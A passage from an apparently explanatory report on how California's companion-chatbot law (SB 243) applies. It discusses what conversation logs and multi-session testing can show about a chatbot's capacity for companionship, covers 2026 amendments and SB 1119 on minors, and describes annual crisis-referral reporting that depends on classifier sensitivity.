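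Logs could settle some of these cases. A few conversations in which a chatbot remembers a user, comforts them and resumes the relationship the next day would be strong evidence that it can do so. The analyst would need to link one person's conversations over time, which is difficult in a collection such as WildChat. Evidence in the logs that people use a supposed customer-service bot for other things would weaken the case that the exclusion covers it.

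Logs are much less useful for showing that a system falls outside the law. If a sample of 10,000 conversations shows no companionship, the chatbot might be incapable of it, or nobody might have sought it. Testers who seek a relationship over several sessions would provide better evidence. Even then, a court would have to decide what counts as a social need and how well a chatbot must meet it.

The wording has also begun to change. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records that a law passed on September 10, 2026 amends the section containing the definition, so operators can't rely on the 2025 text alone. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that on the same day the governor signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots.

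From July 2027, SB 243 as enacted requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The number of referrals will depend on how sensitive each operator's classifier is, as well as on how many users are in distress.
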